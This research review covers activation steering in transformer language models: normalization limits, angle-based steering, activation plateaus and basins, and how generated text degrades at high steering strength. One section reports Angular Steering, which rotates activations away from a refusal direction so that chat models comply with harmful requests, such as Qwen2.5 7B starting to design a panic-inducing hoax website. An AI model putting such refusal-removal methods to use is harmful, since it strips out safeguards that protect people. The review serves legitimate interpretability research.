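As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the output stops depending on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for transformers that normalize the input to each step. Their argument starts by writing the stream at the last layer as

$h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$,

where $h$ is the activation at the injection layer and $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything the later layers add. Each later layer computes its addition from normalized inputs, whose size has a fixed limit however large $\alpha$ is. Its output is therefore bounded, and so is the sum $R(\alpha)$.

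Normalization ignores positive scaling, so dividing by $|\alpha|$ first makes no difference:

$\mathrm{LN}(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)) = \mathrm{LN}\!\left(\pm v + \dfrac{h + R(\alpha)}{|\alpha|}\right)$.

The sign is that of $\alpha$. The numerator of the fraction stays bounded while the denominator grows, so the fraction goes to zero and the right-hand side goes to $\mathrm{LN}(\pm v)$. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix $W$, which turns the final activation into logits, gives the limit

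$y(\alpha) \to \mathrm{LN}(\pm v)\,W^\top$.

The proof requires $v$ to be nonzero at the position in question. With LayerNorm, at least two entries of $v$ must also differ, because if they were all equal, subtracting their average would leave the zero vector.

The prompt affected the output only through $h$ and $R(\alpha)$, and both have dropped out, so an unfinished sentence about tax returns and one about a bridal shop now get the same next-token probabilities. This happens separately at each steered position, so later tokens can still attend to the unsteered part of the prompt. That helps explain how GPT-2-XL could still write readable abuse under the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at +10, even though that addition would turn a perpendicular activation by about 84°.

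The logits here settle at finite values, so each token's probability settles at a fixed value above zero, whereas in the simplified model the tokens with the highest log-odds end up with all the probability.

With RMSNorm, $\mathrm{LN}(-v)$ is exactly $-\mathrm{LN}(v)$, so the logits at extreme negative strength are those at extreme positive strength with the signs flipped. The most likely tokens are then the ones that were least likely at extreme positive strength. These tokens need not express the opposite concept, which may be why Taimeskhanov and colleagues found nothing related to the concept among the top tokens at strongly negative $\alpha$.

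Cross-entropy levels off for the same reason. If the model gives every context the same distribution $q$, its average loss is

$-\sum_z p(z) \log q(z)$,

where $p(z)$ is how often token $z$ occurs in the test text overall. This number doesn't contain $\alpha$. It is finite and usually high, and it can differ between positive and negative steering. Without normalization, the loss would eventually rise in proportion to $\alpha$. The plateaus that Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured on web text therefore mean that the vector has displaced the prompt, and a flat stretch of the curve at high strength is no sign that the model tolerates steering well.

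In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found separate evidence while mapping the regions of activation space that natural text occupies. They first moved activations along straight lines. At large norms, a layer came close to adding a constant to its input, as the proof predicts, because the normalized input had stopped changing. They then switched to circles around the origin, which keep the norm fixed.

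### Steering by angle

If normalization preserves only direction, an experimenter can set an angle instead of a coefficient. Vu and Nguyen did this for refusal. They recorded normalized activations at the last token of 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions, then computed the difference between the harmful and harmless means at two points in every layer, just before attention and just before the feed-forward network. They used the difference most similar to all the others as the refusal direction, and derived a second axis from the direction in which the differences vary most across layers.

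These two axes define a plane. Angular Steering takes the part of an activation that lies in this plane, rotates it to a chosen angle and leaves the rest unchanged. An angle of 0° points along the refusal direction. The method preserves the activation's length and limits how much the activation can change. For example, if an activation has length 100 and its part in the plane has length 30, rotating that part by 180° turns the whole activation by only 35°. An adaptive variant rotates only activations that already point partly towards refusal.

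Vu and Nguyen applied the adaptive variant before every attention and feed-forward step in six chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, varying the angle in steps of 10° around the full circle. Over the circle, the models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back to refusing. When asked for a hoax website that would cause panic, Qwen2.5 7B refused at 20° and described a fictional example at 100°. At 200° it started to design the site, and at 300° it called the idea unethical and offered a page about spotting misinformation.

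Vu and Nguyen also ran six benchmarks, cut to 100 questions each, at every angle. Most models stayed close to their unsteered accuracy throughout and sometimes exceeded it. Qwen2.5 3B lost accuracy on all the benchmarks between 160° and 280°. They attribute this to other features that share the plane with refusal, a problem they expect to be worse in small models. Without the adaptive rule, both 3B models often wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles, and Qwen2.5 3B produced stray refusals in Chinese to English prompts. The rotation preserved the activation's length at all these angles, so keeping the length fixed isn't enough to prevent these failures.

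The choice of plane made a much larger difference. Vu and Nguyen compared their fixed plane with a separate plane for each activation, spanned by that activation and the refusal direction. Ordinary addition moves the activation within this plane. They measured the perplexity of the steered text under the unsteered model.

| Model | Unsteered | Highest on the circle, fixed plane | Highest on the circle, plane through each activation |
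|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.6 | 4.0 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.6 | 2.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.2 | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0 | 17.2 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 15.7 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 2.3 | 35.1 |

Both rotations preserve length, but the geometry suggests why one is so much more damaging. When the rotation plane contains the whole activation, rotating to 0° replaces all of it with the refusal direction, whatever the prompt was. An infinitely strong addition would reach the same direction. Rotating to 90° removes only the refusal component, and benchmark scores returned close to normal at that angle.

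Angular Steering did not clearly beat addition at changing refusal. When both methods were tuned and worked in the plane through each activation, they scored identically on one standard measure of harmful compliance on all six models (for example, 0.875 for Qwen2.5 7B). This is roughly what one would expect, since addition followed by normalization is a rotation in that plane. Angular Steering's practical advantage is that it is easier to tune. Vu and Nguyen searched over a single angle between 0° and 360°, while addition needed a coefficient with no fixed range for each layer.

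### Whether to keep the length fixed

Aparin and Gaintseva tested the direction and length of activations separately, on truthfulness, toxicity and two sets of film reviews labelled by sentiment. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recognize each concept from a model's activations. Rescaling every activation to length 1 changed the probes' accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing, so at least for these concepts, the information is in the direction.

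They then steered at 75% depth and measured strength by the cosine of the angle between the steered activation and the steering vector. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°. If the activation starts perpendicular to the vector, reaching that angle requires adding a multiple of the vector about as long as the activation, which makes the activation 1.4 times as long.

For ordinary addition with one coefficient for all tokens, restoring the activation's original length afterwards made little difference. When the addition was instead chosen separately for each token, so that every token reached exactly the same cosine, restoring the length at high cosines gave much higher perplexity and lower exam scores than leaving the activation longer.

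To isolate the effect of length, one experiment rotated every activation to a fixed cosine and multiplied its length by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered value, and the gain in the target behaviour in percentage points.

| Cosine | Perplexity, length × 0.9 | Perplexity, length unchanged | Perplexity, length × 1.2 | Gain, length unchanged | Gain, length × 1.2 |
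|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 263 | 152 | 84 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that angle controls the concept and length controls stability. At a cosine of 0.7, the longer activation lowered perplexity in every run, and the overall reduction was from 152 to 84 times the model's normal level. But the model is useless at either level, so the evidence for lengthening activations is strongest at settings nobody would want to use. At a cosine of 0.3, where steering already achieves most of its gain with a tolerable rise in perplexity, length hardly matters.

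Their explanation is that a longer activation has more capacity, which leaves room for information other than the concept. I find this hard to reconcile with normalization, because later layers receive the same rescaled vector whatever the activation's length.

Dilution is a simpler possible explanation. Large rotations create activations unlike those the model normally computes, and later layers may produce poor outputs from them. Lengthening the activation makes those outputs a smaller share of the final sum.

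The direction of the part of the activation perpendicular to the steering vector also matters. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated this part by 0.2 radians (about 11°) while keeping the activation's length and its cosine with the steering vector fixed. Perplexity rose by a little over a fifth on average, and by more when the rotation was along the directions in which activations vary most.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they fix the activation's length at different places. Vu and Nguyen rotate the normalized input to attention or the feed-forward network. Nothing rescales that input again, so a longer vector would directly change the computation. That is a good reason to preserve length there, although their comparisons vary the rotation plane or the method, never the length alone. Aparin and Gaintseva change the residual stream, which the next layer rescales. There, the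 evidence shows no general advantage to a fixed length, and at large angles it favours letting the activation grow. They tested only one depth, three quarters of the way through the layers. If dilution is the cause, length should matter more for earlier injections, because more updates follow them.

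## How later layers correct or carry on a perturbation

Normalization determines how far an added vector rotates an activation, but later layers don't respond in proportion to that rotation. In trained models, a 20° rotation may leave the output almost unchanged, while a slightly larger one that crosses some threshold may produce a different output.

### Plateaus around real activations

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took activations after the first of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, at the last token of ten-token snippets of web text, and rotated them in random directions without changing their length. They measured the effect by the KL divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the rotation. The divergence stayed near zero until the rotation reached about 40°, and they called this flat stretch around a real activation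 a plateau. When they started from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the divergence rose immediately. A perpendicular vector has to be about 84% as long as the activation to turn it by 40°, so fairly strong additions can still do very little.

Heimersheim and Mendel tested a prediction about superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions. It does this by giving the concepts directions that are only nearly perpendicular, so each active concept produces a faint false reading on many others. The network has to keep these errors from adding up, and it could do so if later layers ignored any concept whose reading fell below a threshold. A random rotation spreads over thousands of concepts and stays below the threshold for nearly all of them, while a good steering vector concentrates on a few.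 Heimersheim and Mendel also raised the objection that GPT-2 may just behave oddly on unusual activations, in a way that happens to match the theory.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as the last word. They moved the first prompt's activation in a straight line to the second's, just after the first layer, and ran the rest of the model from 50 points along the way. The final activation stayed close to its starting value, jumped near the middle, and then stayed close to its end value.

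For a pair of sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was nearly linear. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both activations lie in the same stable region. However, they scaled every curve to run from 0 to 1, so the nearly straight line may represent a small change that the scaling enlarged.

The main experiments used OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Before training, the curves were almost straight. The jump grew steeper with training and was steeper in larger models. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models showed similar results, but Gemma did not.

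### How small corrections add up

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced the same effect through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. The sharpness depended most on the number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement, although early layers sharpened the boundary more than late ones.

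As a made-up example, let $x$ be an activation's position between two real activations, from 0 at one to 1 at the other, and suppose each layer replaces $x$ with $3x^2 - 2x^3$. Each layer then moves the activation slightly towards the nearer real activation.

| Starting position | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
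| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Later layers almost completely reverse a push that moves an activation 30% of the way to its target, but the same layers carry an activation pushed 60% of the way on to 90%.

To find which component causes the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze either attention or the feed-forward networks by replacing their outputs at every layer with the average over the whole interpolation. Freezing attention had little effect, but freezing the feed-forward networks removed the plateaus completely. The feed-forward networks were also much more sensitive to small input changes at the boundary than on the plateaus.

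### Mapping basins with circles

Finlayson and colleagues describe these regions as attracting basins, and mapped them in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each of their probes is a circle through an activation $x$,

$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x \rVert\,(\hat{x}\cos\theta + u\sin\theta)$,

where $\hat{x}$ is $x$ rescaled to length 1 and $u$ is a perpendicular vector of length 1. The circle starts at the activation, points along $u$ at 90° and reaches $-x$ at 180°. Passing every point through a block $f$ of one or more layers gives a closed curve, $\eta(\theta) = f(\gamma(\theta))$.

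They compute two quantities from this curve. Norm growth, $\lVert \eta(\theta) \rVert / \lVert \gamma(\theta) \rVert$, is the factor by which the block lengthens the activation. Speed, $\lVert \dot{\eta}(\theta) \rVert$, is how fast the output moves as the input turns. A basin is a stretch of low speed between faster stretches, where the block's outputs for neighbouring inputs are closer together than they are on either side.

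Three kinds of synthetic activations served as comparisons. Norm-matched activations had realistic lengths but random directions. Shuffled activations took each entry from a different real activation, which kept the statistics of each entry but destroyed the relations between entries. Gaussian activations were random draws with the mean and covariance of real activations, so they kept the correlations between pairs of entries.

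Around a real activation, norm growth is modest, and it rises steeply once the circle has turned far enough. The activation itself often sits on a small bump at the bottom of this dip. Gaussian and shuffled activations also fall in the dip but mostly miss the bump, and many layers make them shorter. If a layer adds $r$ to an activation $x$, the squared length changes by

$2\,x \cdot r + \lVert r \rVert^2$,

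which is negative only if $r$ points substantially against $x$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this is unlikely to happen by chance.

A threshold on norm growth separates real activations from synthetic ones at many layers. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that norm growth ranks a random real activation above a random synthetic one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Gaussian, best layer | Gaussian, last layer measured | Shuffled, best layer |
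|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 (layer 18) | 0.555 (layer 31) | 1.000 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 (layer 21) | 0.742 (layer 31) | 0.990 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 (layer 26) | 0.478 (layer 36) | 0.998 |

Picking the best of 13 to 15 layers inflates the scores a little, but most of the layers measured in each model scored above 0.8 even for Gaussian activations.

Synthetic activations also became more like real ones as they moved through the model. In Llama, their norm growth gradually approached that of real activations, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction. Dilution might explain part of this, since each layer adds its own output and the injected vector becomes a smaller share of the sum.

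Real activations differed from synthetic ones in speed over several layers, measured on circles through two activations, but not in speed across a single layer. Between two real activations, speed rose to a peak, or barrier, where the layers stretch the space and push the two activations apart. Pairs of synthetic activations generally shared one basin with no barrier. On 128 new pairs, barrier height alone separated real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996, depending on the model and the type of synthetic activation.

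### Steering from one basin to another

If this picture is right, a weak steering vector leaves an activation in its original basin, and later layers largely undo the change. A stronger vector pushes the activation over the barrier, and later layers then draw it into the next basin. A vector that is too strong pushes the activation past that basin as well.

Finlayson and colleagues first studied refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. When the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", its activations lay in one basin, and many had a second, shallower basin nearby in the refusal direction. Moving only the first answer token's activation into that second basin made the model refuse. The activations of later tokens fell in the refusal basin without being steered. Some of this persistence probably comes from the text, because later tokens could attend to the opening words of a refusal.

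A larger test, on languages, used the difference between Llama 3.1 8B's mean activations on Chinese and English Wikipedia at layer 16 of 32. Activations along this vector showed two basins, one where the model predicted English tokens and one where it predicted Chinese tokens. Greek also had a basin, and the English basin was the largest of the three.

Steering with the difference between two average activations can overshoot. Suppose the average English and Chinese activations both have length 100 and lie 60° apart. Adding the difference once moves the English average onto the Chinese one. Adding it twice turns it 30° too far, and stronger additions approach the direction of the difference, which is 60° past the Chinese average. Individual tokens also start at different distances from the barrier, so one fixed strength can't suit them all.

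The adaptive method therefore sets the strength separately for each token. It measures speed along the steering direction and finds the basin containing the unsteered activation. It then chooses the strength that moves the activation to the deepest speed minimum further along, up to a maximum strength. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, which often means the output is already Chinese, the method doesn't steer. If there is no other basin, it uses a fixed strength tuned on other text. Finlayson and colleagues call the method parameter-free. This is slightly overstated, because the method has a maximum strength and a tuned fallback, though the fallback applied to fewer than 0.5% of tokens.

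They compared it with three alternatives. Untuned steering adds the difference of averages once. Tuned steering uses the single best strength found on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. The oracle uses the strength that works best for each token, which can only be chosen once the results are known, so it is an upper limit and can't be used in practice. The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese or in another language, on 10,000 tokens from each source. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

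| Strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other web text | Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.16% | 59.23% | 18.74% | 58.61% |
| Tuned | 11.18% | 68.07% | 8.18% | 74.81% |
| Adaptive | 10.55% | 69.10% | 6.61% | 77.94% |
| Oracle | 4.43% | 79.13% | 3.92% | 82.36% |

Finlayson and colleagues report that adaptive steering reduced non-Chinese tokens by 19% and increased Chinese tokens by 4%. These are relative changes on web text, and the absolute changes were 1.6 and 3.1 percentage points. Tuning a single fixed strength had already cut non-Chinese tokens by more than ten percentage points. Adaptive steering closed a little over a third of the remaining gap to the oracle on web text, but less than a tenth on Wikipedia.

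The improvements are statistically significant, so the position of the basins carries information about the right strength for each token. Basins may not be necessary, though. A simpler rule that moved every activation to the same position along the steering vector would also adapt to each token and might do as well, but the comparison didn't include one. The test also measured only the script of a single next token, so it doesn't show whether the model would write sensible Chinese.

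### Layers that oppose the previous layer

Because layers only add to the residual stream, a later layer can cancel a steering vector only by adding a vector that points the opposite way. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's additions on ordinary text. Averaged over about 100,000 tokens, the cosine similarity between the vectors that adjacent layers add was about −0.2, while for layers further apart it was mostly zero or positive. If two adjacent layers add vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first.

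The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. It was absent from GPT-2 and Phi.

Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's addition by factors from 0 to 2 to test whether the next layer responds to it. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the addition entirely, the next layer often pushed in the direction of the missing addition, as if replacing it. With some exceptions, the opposition began to weaken at larger factors, above 2 according to the main text and above 3 according to the appendix.

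If later layers can correct a perturbation only up to some limit, they would cancel much of a moderate steering vector but only a small part of a very long one. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be why some researchers have had to amplify features to ten times their highest observed value, but they didn't test this by steering. Normalization alone could also produce such a limit.

Layers also correct changes in some directions more than in others. For a small change $\Delta$ in a layer's input, the output it adds to the residual stream changes by about $J\Delta$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of the layer's derivatives. If the change lies along an eigenvector of the symmetric part of $J$, $(J + J^\top)/2$, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the layer multiplies the change's component in that direction by about $1 + \lambda$. An eigenvalue of −1 therefore means that the layer cancels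 this component completely, and 0.5 means that the component grows by half.

Patrawala and colleagues examined the 50 eigenvectors most strongly present in the previous layer's addition. The eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5 where adjacent layers opposed each other, and around 0 where they didn't. These 50 directions cover only a little more than 15% of the variance in the addition, but the result suggests that the layer after the injection may cancel one steering vector and amplify another of the same length.

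Their proposed explanation is that one layer activates several candidate features and the next, with more context, suppresses the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might activate features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might keep only the one for millions. They didn't test this idea directly.

Opposition between adjacent layers can't be the whole cause of plateaus, since GPT-2 has clear plateaus without it.

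### Do concept directions get through more easily?

If later layers correct errors caused by superposition, they should be more sensitive to a real concept direction than to a mixture of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by rotating activations at layer 2 and measuring the change at the second-to-last layer. They recorded the angle at which this change crossed a threshold, both for two individual directions and for mixtures of them. Most of these experiments used Gemma 2 9B. Its activations resisted small rotations, although Janiak and colleagues had found Gemma to be an exception to this pattern.

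Write $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ for the threshold angles of the two pure directions, and $\beta$ for the threshold angle of a mixture with mixing angle $\varphi$. They fitted the exponent $p$ in

$\left(\dfrac{\sin\beta\cos\varphi}{\sin\beta_1}\right)^p + \left(\dfrac{\sin\beta\sin\varphi}{\sin\beta_2}\right)^p = 1$.

At $p = 2$, a mixture crosses the threshold at the same size as a pure direction, after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each. At higher $p$, the mixture must be larger to cross it.

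The candidates for real concept directions came from three methods. Contrastive directions are differences between mean activations, like most steering vectors. Sparse-autoencoder directions come from a network trained to split activations into a few active features. MELBO directions come from a search for vectors with a large effect on later layers.

| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% confidence interval |
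|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The directions in the fourth row are the most demanding control, because they are also averages of differences between real activations and lack only a shared concept. In related work from 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel reported that rotating an activation towards another real activation took it off the plateau sooner than rotating it in a random direction. Heimersheim later lost confidence in that result after a comparison with a better baseline, because differences between the baselines could explain much of it.

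The preference for concept directions is real but small. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula gives $\sin\beta = 2^{1/2 - 1/p}\sin\beta_1$. At $p = 2.42$, the mixture requires a push about 6% larger than either direction alone, compared with 41% if the two directions had independent thresholds.

The exponent $p$ for contrastive directions stayed above 2 in all six models tested and at injection layers 2, 5, 10 and 20. The exponent for whatever features the models use may be higher, because steering vectors match those features imperfectly. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions but only between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. However, a high exponent doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary searches, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found high-exponent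 directions that didn't otherwise behave like features.

### Learned mechanism or side effect

Normalization and saturation limit the effect of adding a large vector in any transformer that normalizes its inputs, even an untrained one. They don't explain plateaus by themselves, because randomly initialized models have normalization but no plateaus. Plateaus also appear when an activation is rotated without changing its length, so they don't depend on the vector making the activation longer.

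Shinkle and Heimersheim tested normalization more directly, using a version of GPT-2 Large in which other researchers had replaced LayerNorm with a linear operation. Its plateaus were almost identical to those of the ordinary model. But it had begun as an ordinary GPT-2, so it might have kept a mechanism that it learned with the help of normalization. They also found that activations between two plateaus were shorter than those on either side. Adding the same vector changes the direction of a shorter activation more, so normalization may sharpen the boundary between plateaus in models that have it.

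Opposition between adjacent layers also develops with training. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent sign of it after 5% of pretraining, but it had appeared by 21%. The opposition persisted in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which also normalize what each layer adds, and it acted on particular directions instead of shrinking the whole addition. These results count against one explanation they considered, that layers add too much because normalization removes the residual stream's length from their input, and the next layer corrects the excess.

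Training therefore produces these corrections, but they may not serve to correct errors. A model that predicts discrete tokens could learn to treat similar activations alike and to separate them sharply where the prediction changes. Classifiers similarly stretch activation space near their decision boundaries. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus could reflect this kind of general robustness. They also consider that later layers might return activations to a curved surface where natural ones lie, without using fixed concept directions. The exponents above 2 show that the model treats some directions differently, as the error-correction theory predicted, but they don't rule out these alternatives.

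### Measuring how far an activation is off distribution

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering does. In this strict sense, even a tiny steering vector takes an activation off distribution. The possible prompts are countable, so the activations they produce leave almost all of a continuous space empty, and a difference-of-means vector has essentially no chance of moving one of these activations onto another. Even a vector chosen to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next. But the theorem applies equally to strengths of 0.001 and 100, so it can't explain why the first leaves the text intact and the second ruins it.

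Comparing summary statistics gives a graded measure but misses a lot. Later layers treat Gaussian activations differently from real ones even when the mean and covariance match. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports that activations assembled from sparse-autoencoder features could pass for real ones in a test of sensitivity but had no plateaus around them. A more detailed model of the distribution might do better. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, that is trained on activations and used to keep steered activations close to natural ones.

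Another way to judge whether an activation is natural is by how later layers respond to it, as in the norm-growth and barrier tests. By that standard, an English activation that lands in the Chinese basin might count as nearly natural, even though no prompt produces it. The published scores cover synthetic activations, not steered ones, so they don't show at what strength a steered activation stops resembling a natural one.

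Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, distinguish harmless departures from natural activations, which lie in directions that later computation ignores, from pernicious ones, which activate a pathway that the model doesn't use on natural text. They had no general method for telling the two apart, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that without one, a successful intervention may provide little evidence about how the model normally works. For example, a steering vector could reliably make a model write about weddings through a mechanism that the model doesn't use when it reads about them.

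## How generated text breaks down at high strength

When steering is too strong, the text can get stuck in a loop, stop early, wander off topic or keep the form of an answer without its content. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* (2026) studies seven alignment-related behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It sorts failures into repetition collapse and truncation collapse, where the answer ends too soon. It gives a numerical criterion for each and finds that collapse can set in abruptly.

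### Forms of breakdown

Repetition ranges from single words to whole phrases. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) shows that constant steering can produce text such as "Since Since Since...". At very high strength, the next-token distribution is nearly the same at every steered position, so the model keeps drawing from the same few words.

The favoured token can also be a punctuation mark, like the hyphens and full stops that dominated some of the curves for "evil". *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports a direction that made Qwen3 1.7B put a comma after every word: ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings,". After a few words, the pattern itself makes another comma likely.

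Steering can make answers stop early by raising the logit of the token that ends an answer. Sampling that token once ends the answer, so even a small probability matters. If it rises to 2% at every position, about half of all answers end within 34 tokens. Readers would hardly notice an ordinary word with the same probability.

Text that drifts off topic can remain fluent. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered summaries of news articles towards positive sentiment. One article reported criticism of the airline Finnair for flying over Ukraine. With the steering vector scaled by 1.5, Llama 3.2 1B wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers".

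A model can recover from drift while it is still being steered. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that in 3.8% of cases Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. Smaller models did this less often.

A model can also lose the content of a task but keep its layout. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen simultaneously subtracted three sparse-autoencoder features related to philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder from Qwen3 1.7B. When asked for a tomato soup recipe, the model wrote the title "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and listed "Tomato Vc. 100+" as the main ingredient.

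### How a constant addition compounds

Steering usually adds the same vector at every generated token, but its effect can grow over the course of an answer, partly because each new token also depends on the text generated so far. For example, steering can make the word "wedding" more likely. Once that word appears in the text, it makes other wedding words more likely, even without steering.

An invented example shows how a loop can start. Suppose a wedding word has log-odds of −5 as the next token, each wedding word among the last twenty tokens adds 1 to those log-odds, and steering adds 3.

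| Wedding words in the last 20 tokens | Chance of another, unsteered | Chance of another, steered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 12% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 27% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 12% | 73% |
| 4 | 27% | 88% |

Without steering, one wedding word leads to about 0.4 more over the next twenty tokens, so a run of them soon ends. With steering, one wedding word leads to more than five, each of which makes further wedding words more likely.

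Loops in unsteered text depend on sampled words in a similar way. *FOCUS &amp; RePAIR* (2026) tested replacing two tokens at the point where a loop began with other likely candidates, then letting the model continue. This cut the rate of looping from 5.9% to 0.7% under random sampling, and from 26.6% to 10.8% when the model always chose the most likely token. The fix would probably work less well under constant steering, because the vector keeps pushing towards the same words after the replacement. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports that switching to random sampling had no consistent effect on degeneration caused by steering.

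The effect also builds up through attention. For each position, an attention layer computes a key, which helps determine how much later positions attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive. The model stores both in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. In layers after the injection, the steering vector affects the keys and values of steered positions.

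As a simplification, suppose steering shifts the value at every steered position by the same vector $s$. Let $u_i$ be the unsteered value at position $i$, $a_i$ the attention weight on it, and $m_i$ equal to 1 if the position is steered and 0 otherwise. Attention then returns

$\sum_i a_i(u_i + m_i s) = \sum_i a_i u_i + p\,s$,

where $p = \sum_i a_i m_i$ is the share of attention that goes to steered positions. If the experimenter steers only the answer, $p$ starts low, because nearly all the text so far is the unsteered prompt. It rises as the answer gets longer. Each new token therefore receives the vector directly and a growing contribution from earlier tokens. Since $p$ can't exceed 1, this contribution levels off within any one layer, but the next layer computes its keys and values from activations that already contain it.

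Switching steering off halfway through generation leaves the steered words and their cached keys and values in place. Recomputing the cache from the same text without steering would leave only the words, so comparing the two conditions would show how much the words and the cache each contribute to any remaining effect. The cache can carry an effect by itself. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that edits the cached keys and values once and adds nothing during generation, and reports that this is more stable than continuous steering.

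### Longer outputs and conversations

If the effect compounds, steering more tokens at the same strength should do more damage. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Token, Right Time* on Gemma 2 2B, with a vector for reducing toxicity. They chose which tokens to steer either at random or with a controller that steered more often when the recent text had fallen short of the target behaviour.

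| Share of tokens steered | Perplexity, random choice | Repetition of three-token sequences, random choice | Perplexity, controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.0 | 0.01 | 23.0 |
| 20% | 25.6 | 0.02 | 22.8 |
| 50% | 30.2 | 0.04 | 23.9 |
| 80% | 39.9 | 0.09 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 41.2 | 0.09 | – |

When the tokens to steer are chosen at random, perplexity rises faster and faster up to 80% of tokens steered, as expected from compounding. But the last increase is small and the margins of error at the high end are more than 6 points, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence. The two methods differ more clearly at 80%, where both add the same vector equally often but the controller avoids most of the damage by skipping tokens that already express the behaviour. When steering towards fear or sadness, the controller achieved about 90% of the full effect by steering half of the tokens.

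These runs all included safeguards, such as restoring each activation's length and penalizing repeated words. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that safeguards cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition by about two thirds.

The effect has more time to build up in a conversation. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, steered Qwen3 8B for 20 turns and kept the key-value cache from one turn to the next. With an ordinary difference-of-means vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck in repetition loops. They also tested vectors after filtering out variation shared with other concepts, such as topic and writing style. These kept a score of 80% over the 20 turns, so constant steering doesn't always ruin a long conversation.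 If a vector also carries an unwanted habit, steering adds that habit at every token.

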